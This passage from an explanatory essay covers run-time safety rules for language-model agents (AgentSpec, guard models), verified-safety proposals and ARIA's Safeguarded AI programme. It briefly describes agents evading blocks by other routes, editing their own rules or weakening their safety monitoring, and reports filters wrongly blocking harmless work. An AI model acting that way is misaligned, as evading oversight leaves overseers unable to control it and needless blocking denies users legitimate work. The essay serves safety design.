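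Under the EU's standard procedure for examining a product type, the manufacturer must inform the notified body of any change that could affect compliance, and the body must approve it, even if the change was planned. A notified body could perhaps approve a retraining procedure once instead of each new version, but the Regulation doesn't set out how. A manufacturer that retrained every week would also have to keep track of about 260 versions, because the log of safety software must cover five years.

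Such a plan should limit the number of versions the manufacturer can test, or require new test data for each one. If an unsafe version has a 5 per cent chance of passing and the manufacturer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The plan should also require the manufacturer to check which people the network misses. A new version could reduce the total from 20 misses to 15 and still be unacceptable if the 15 include every wheelchair user in the test.

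Pre-approved changes are a good way to reduce delay, at least for small changes and modest reliability targets, but they do not provide the missing evidence of reliability. If collecting 60 million encounters was infeasible for the first version, it will also be infeasible for each weekly update, so manufacturers can only use the plan to confirm that a new version is about as good as the last one.

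The robot with the scanner avoids most of this difficulty. Its manufacturer can retrain the learned controller every night, as long as the new version still has no access to the speed limit, the protective fields or the brakes. The manufacturer could also add a learned camera detector that can slow the robot down but cannot shorten a field or cancel a stop. Each time the scanner detected a person, the manufacturer could check whether the camera had detected them too, and so build a record of the camera's misses at no extra risk to the people in the warehouse.

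## Language-model agents under run-time rules

A language-model agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as running a command or changing a database record. The program shows the model the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Researchers now put filters between these agents and their tools, much as engineers put filters between learned controllers and machines.

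### A rule for an agent that deletes files

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such filters. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings or the end of its task. The enforcement is what the program does if the condition is true: stop the task, ask the user, tell the model to reconsider, or carry out an action the developer chose in advance.

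With the components that Wang and colleagues describe, a rule for an agent that might delete files could look like this:

```
rule @confirm_deletion
trigger PythonREPL
check is_destructive_cmd
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before the PythonREPL tool runs any of the agent's Python code, the program evaluates the function is_destructive_cmd. If the result is true, the program pauses and asks the user whether to continue.

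Writing that function is the hard part. A simple version searches the code for "rm", the Linux command that deletes files. It would miss Python's own deletion functions and code that erases a file's contents by opening it for writing. It would also interrupt an agent that was only deleting its own temporary files.

A list of forbidden commands still permits any harmful command the developer forgot to include. It is safer to list what is allowed, such as deletion inside one working folder, and block everything else. Wang and colleagues did this for a household robot, which may pour liquid only onto listed objects such as houseplants. If a plant is missing from the list, the robot refuses to water it, which is better than pouring water on a laptop.

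### AgentSpec's results

The coding test used 750 dangerous instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, with one rule per category. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. The paper's headline figure of over 90 per cent seems to exclude two categories in which the agent ran code 58 times without carrying out the dangerous instructions.

The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, found 58 harmless and let them run. So about one alarm in six was false, even though every instruction in the test was meant to be dangerous. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it can't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work. It also didn't test a rule against deletion, because the agent ran no code for any of the 30 instructions to delete sensitive files.

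Without rules, the agent in the household-robot test carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

In the driving test, the rules kept a self-driving system within the law in all eight scenarios. One rule increased the car's following and stopping distances when another vehicle came within 10 m. Both the rules and the scenarios came from an earlier project, so the result shows that AgentSpec can express such rules, but not that they would cover unfamiliar situations. *ToolGuardian* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness. Its rules classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but the team had designed the scenarios and the rules together.

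Writing rules by hand takes time, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write some. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code. They missed some because o1 had protected only the system files named in its examples and not similar ones. For the robot, it turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring. For the car, it wrote a speed limit for fog and rain that applied only in the fast lane. People would still have to review such rules, and the error in the speed limit would be easy to overlook.

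The rules add almost no delay. Checking the conditions took about 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose average task took 25 seconds.

### How often filters block legitimate work

Newer tests show why agents need some kind of enforcement. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent not given the policy made forbidden tool calls in over 98 per cent of the episodes designed to provoke them. Including the policy in the agent's instructions sharply reduced the violations, but many remained.

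Separate guard models reduced violations further but also rejected some legitimate requests, about 9 per cent in one configuration and between 6 and 7.5 per cent with a guard trained for the job. In one comparison, successful violations fell by 2.25 percentage points and wrongful blocks rose by the same amount.

Other studies report very different false-alarm rates. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports that a filter halted only 4 of 250 harmless runs, or 1.6 per cent. All four plans contained cautious language, such as a step to check the user's permission, which the filter misclassified as a sign of danger. Although the rate is low, halting such plans discourages caution. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also raised alarms in 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. The figures are not directly comparable because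 the studies used different tasks, and some counted requests while others counted whole runs.

Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm the user. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week, of which 10 are harmful, and a filter stops 95 per cent of the harmful actions and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It will stop nine or ten harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones. If the user has to review each stopped action, they will see about 21 false alarms for every real one, and will probably start approving actions without reading them. Factory workers bypass machine guards that get in the way of their work, and a user can bypass a filter with one click on "always allow".

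*Sapien* (2026) describes a system that avoids asking the user. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the task and the tool descriptions and writes a policy for that task alone. The agent has not yet read any emails or web pages, so an outsider cannot use them to influence the policy. When the system blocks an action, it notifies the agent, which can then try something else. This avoids interrupting the user, but the agent may look for another way to the same forbidden result. Equinix's data centre gateway has a similar weakness because it reports its rejections to the learned controller.

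Filters can sometimes improve performance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small Python checks that compare a proposed action with the current contents of a database. These checks could raise the share of tasks completed because they stopped the agent from making a wrong change that it would not notice and could not recover from. The shield on the simulated robot arm helped in a similar way during training.

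### A proposal to prove that AI systems are safe

Run-time rules mostly check one action at a time, and none of these tests provides a guarantee. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want much stronger assurance for powerful AI systems and argue that testing alone cannot provide it. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

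The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. In the versions that check the system while it runs, an output takes effect only if the verifier approves it.

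SARA shield, the filter for robot arms, is a small working example of this structure. Its world model predicts everywhere a person's body could reach before the arm stops. Its specification forbids harmful contact, and the shield verifies each 4 milliseconds of motion before the arm carries it out. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to much larger problems, such as translating software without introducing security holes, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stabilising the climate.

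### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

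Dickson also argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems far too complex to model, such as human bodies. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

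(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1 per cent, the guarantee is about 99 per cent for 10 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. The formula accounts for the model's errors, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the agent takes more steps. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely.

They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

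Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, it can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. SARA shield likewise assumes only a maximum speed for a person's hand.

It is hard to find a limit that is both true and useful. "Below 5,000 degrees" is more likely to be true than a tighter limit, but it would not help anyone run a reactor. Engineers can measure the maximum speed of a human hand, but an agent that writes to people affects them through what they believe and decide. One reader asked Ammann how anybody could set such a limit for human psychology. Ammann's article already concedes much of this. It recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply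 chains, and says that natural language is too open for the approach to produce safe chatbots.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the authors drafted the proposal, thinks this concession undermines their case. In a comment on Ammann's article, he complains that advocates defend the method's feasibility only for closed, well-understood systems, but justify its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. In an earlier talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supported using AI to write formally verified software but said this was no substitute for work on AI safety.

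### Can anyone specify harm?

Even with a perfect world model, designers must define which outcomes a system should avoid, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work well until a capable system optimises for it, and then stop matching what people mean by harm.

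A reader of Dickson's article gives an example from software. A developer might prove that a program never deletes the wrong file. It would be much harder to prove that the program never sends a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown fault in someone else's database, because the proof would have to cover every system the program might contact.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also require people to define what they want, and that engineers can often specify safety for a whole system when they can't do so for its parts. For example, nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car must not hit anyone" is much easier to write down. Ammann adds that the specification only has to list the states to avoid in one setting, not capture everything people value.

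Ammann also describes a design in which a simple, trusted controller backs up the advanced one. The verifier only has to confirm that the simple controller could still recover after the next step or two. This makes the specification easier to write, but only for tasks that have a trusted controller.

### Where ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the main attempt to put the proposal into practice, a £59 million programme called *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in 2024, with Dalrymple as its first director, and will end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could run valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

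ARIA has since changed the plan. In November 2025, it stopped a funding round for machine learning research shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that ordinary AI progress would probably soon supply many of the capabilities the research was meant to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

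The programme's applications now focus on cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, but the first-round projects are continuing. One first-round team has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, and is working with industrial partners. Industrial process control appears in the programme's new thesis only in a list of possible applications.

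As of December 2026, ARIA does not appear to have published results from a test on a working plant. The move to software is sensible, because software is much easier to model completely than a chemical plant. But it also makes the programme unlikely to settle the dispute over the physical world before the programme ends.

### How agents differ from industrial controllers

BCOOLER, the learned controller for chiller plants, had only 12 settings to choose, and engineers could write limits for each one. An agent that types commands could type about 10⁹⁹ different commands of 50 characters. Many of these have the same effect, so limiting the wording of commands is a poor way to limit their effects.

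Most of these actions also lack a useful measure of distance. A robot can slow down as it approaches a person because its filter tracks the distance between them. There is no similar distance between deleting a temporary file and deleting the customer database, so an agent's filter can usually only allow or block each command. Developers can still limit quantities such as money spent or files deleted per hour, which limits the damage an agent can do before somebody notices.

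Industrial controllers usually have a fallback. The chiller plants had their old rule-based controller, and the operators at Yokkaichi had been running the column by hand for years. If a filter stops an agent that is negotiating with a supplier or repairing a program, no simpler program can take over. Usually the only fallback is a person, who may need an hour to work out what the agent has done.

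Stopping can also leave a task half-finished. A robot arm is safe when it stands still, but an agent that stops after moving 400 of 1,000 customer records may leave both databases unusable. Even AgentSpec's household robot, told to pour water on a laptop, is already holding a full mug when the rule stops it. Databases can partly solve this problem by grouping changes into a transaction that either completes or has no effect. Systems can also keep deleted files for 30 days. But these methods can't recover a payment that the recipient has already spent or undo an email that someone has already read.

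The agent may also be able to alter the protective layer. An interlock in a process plant has its own sensor and wiring, and the learned controller has no command to change them. AgentSpec, by contrast, runs inside the software that operates the agent, between the model's decision and the tool. If the agent can run arbitrary code with the same permissions as that software, it may be able to edit the rules or start a second program that the rules don't cover. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also mentions agents bypassing safeguards.

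*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a design that comes closer to an interlock. It treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and enforces the rules through a monitor entirely outside the agent. The monitor also records which messages and results influenced each action, so it can catch harmful combinations that a filter checking each action alone would permit. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer files and to send emails, but not to email what it read in those files.

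### Which industrial practices carry over

The most useful practice to copy is to put firm limits where the learned component can't change them. For the agent that deletes files, the best limit is probably to run it under an account that can't delete anything outside its working folder. The operating system then enforces the limit however the agent words its command. AgentSpec's rule can still prompt the user about deletions inside the folder, but an error in that rule would no longer endanger files outside it.

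Developers can also make an agent's actions more like those of an industrial controller. For example, they can give a customer service agent one tool that issues refunds of up to £50 each and £1,000 a day in total, instead of full access to the payment system. Both limits are numbers that a separate program can check. The agent becomes less flexible, and some customers will have to wait for a person, but the company knows the most it can lose in refunds each day.

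Gradual introduction also works for agents, which can first draft changes for people to approve, then make small reversible changes themselves, and later make larger ones. As at Yokkaichi, developers can't learn from the advisory period what the rejected proposals would have done, so they should study those separately, for example by running them on a copy of the system.

Companies should count how often their filters act and how often people overrule them. They should also test the filters regularly by having an agent attempt a forbidden action on a harmless target, using the same tools it normally uses. A test that bypasses those tools could mislead, like the one at Texas City, where technicians pushed up a damaged float with a rod and concluded that the alarm worked. Companies also need to decide who may edit the rules and what happens when two rules conflict.

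The mathematics of control barrier functions will rarely apply to language-model agents, because it needs a measurable distance to the limit and a reliable model of how each action changes that distance. Estimates of failure rates are also much weaker for agents. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without a serious failure, the calculation used for Yokkaichi would give an upper limit of about one failure in 3,300 tasks, but only if future tasks resemble past ones. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page will choose a task that the filter handles badly, and can repeat it once it works.

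### The case against the comparison

Someone could argue that these differences make the comparison misleading. Engineers had known the hazards of distillation columns and chiller plants for decades before anyone added a learned controller, and they could list every valve and pump it could move. Companies buy general agents to do tasks that nobody can list in advance. A rule-writer then has to foresee every harmful action, while a capable agent, or an attacker manipulating it, needs to find only one that the rules missed. As agents improve, they will get better at finding such gaps. On this view, terms such as "interlock" and "safety filter" could do harm, because they lend the reputation of industrial safety to software without a known failure rate.

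This argument is largely right about agents with broad access to computers and the internet. Run-time rules are worth having for those agents because they take little effort to add and stop many ordinary mistakes, but they don't guarantee safety. The argument is much less convincing for the refund agent, because its developers know every action it can take and how much each one can cost, and they can enforce the limits on a system that the agent cannot reach. The comparison with industry is therefore most useful before developers deploy an agent, while they can still decide how much access it needs.
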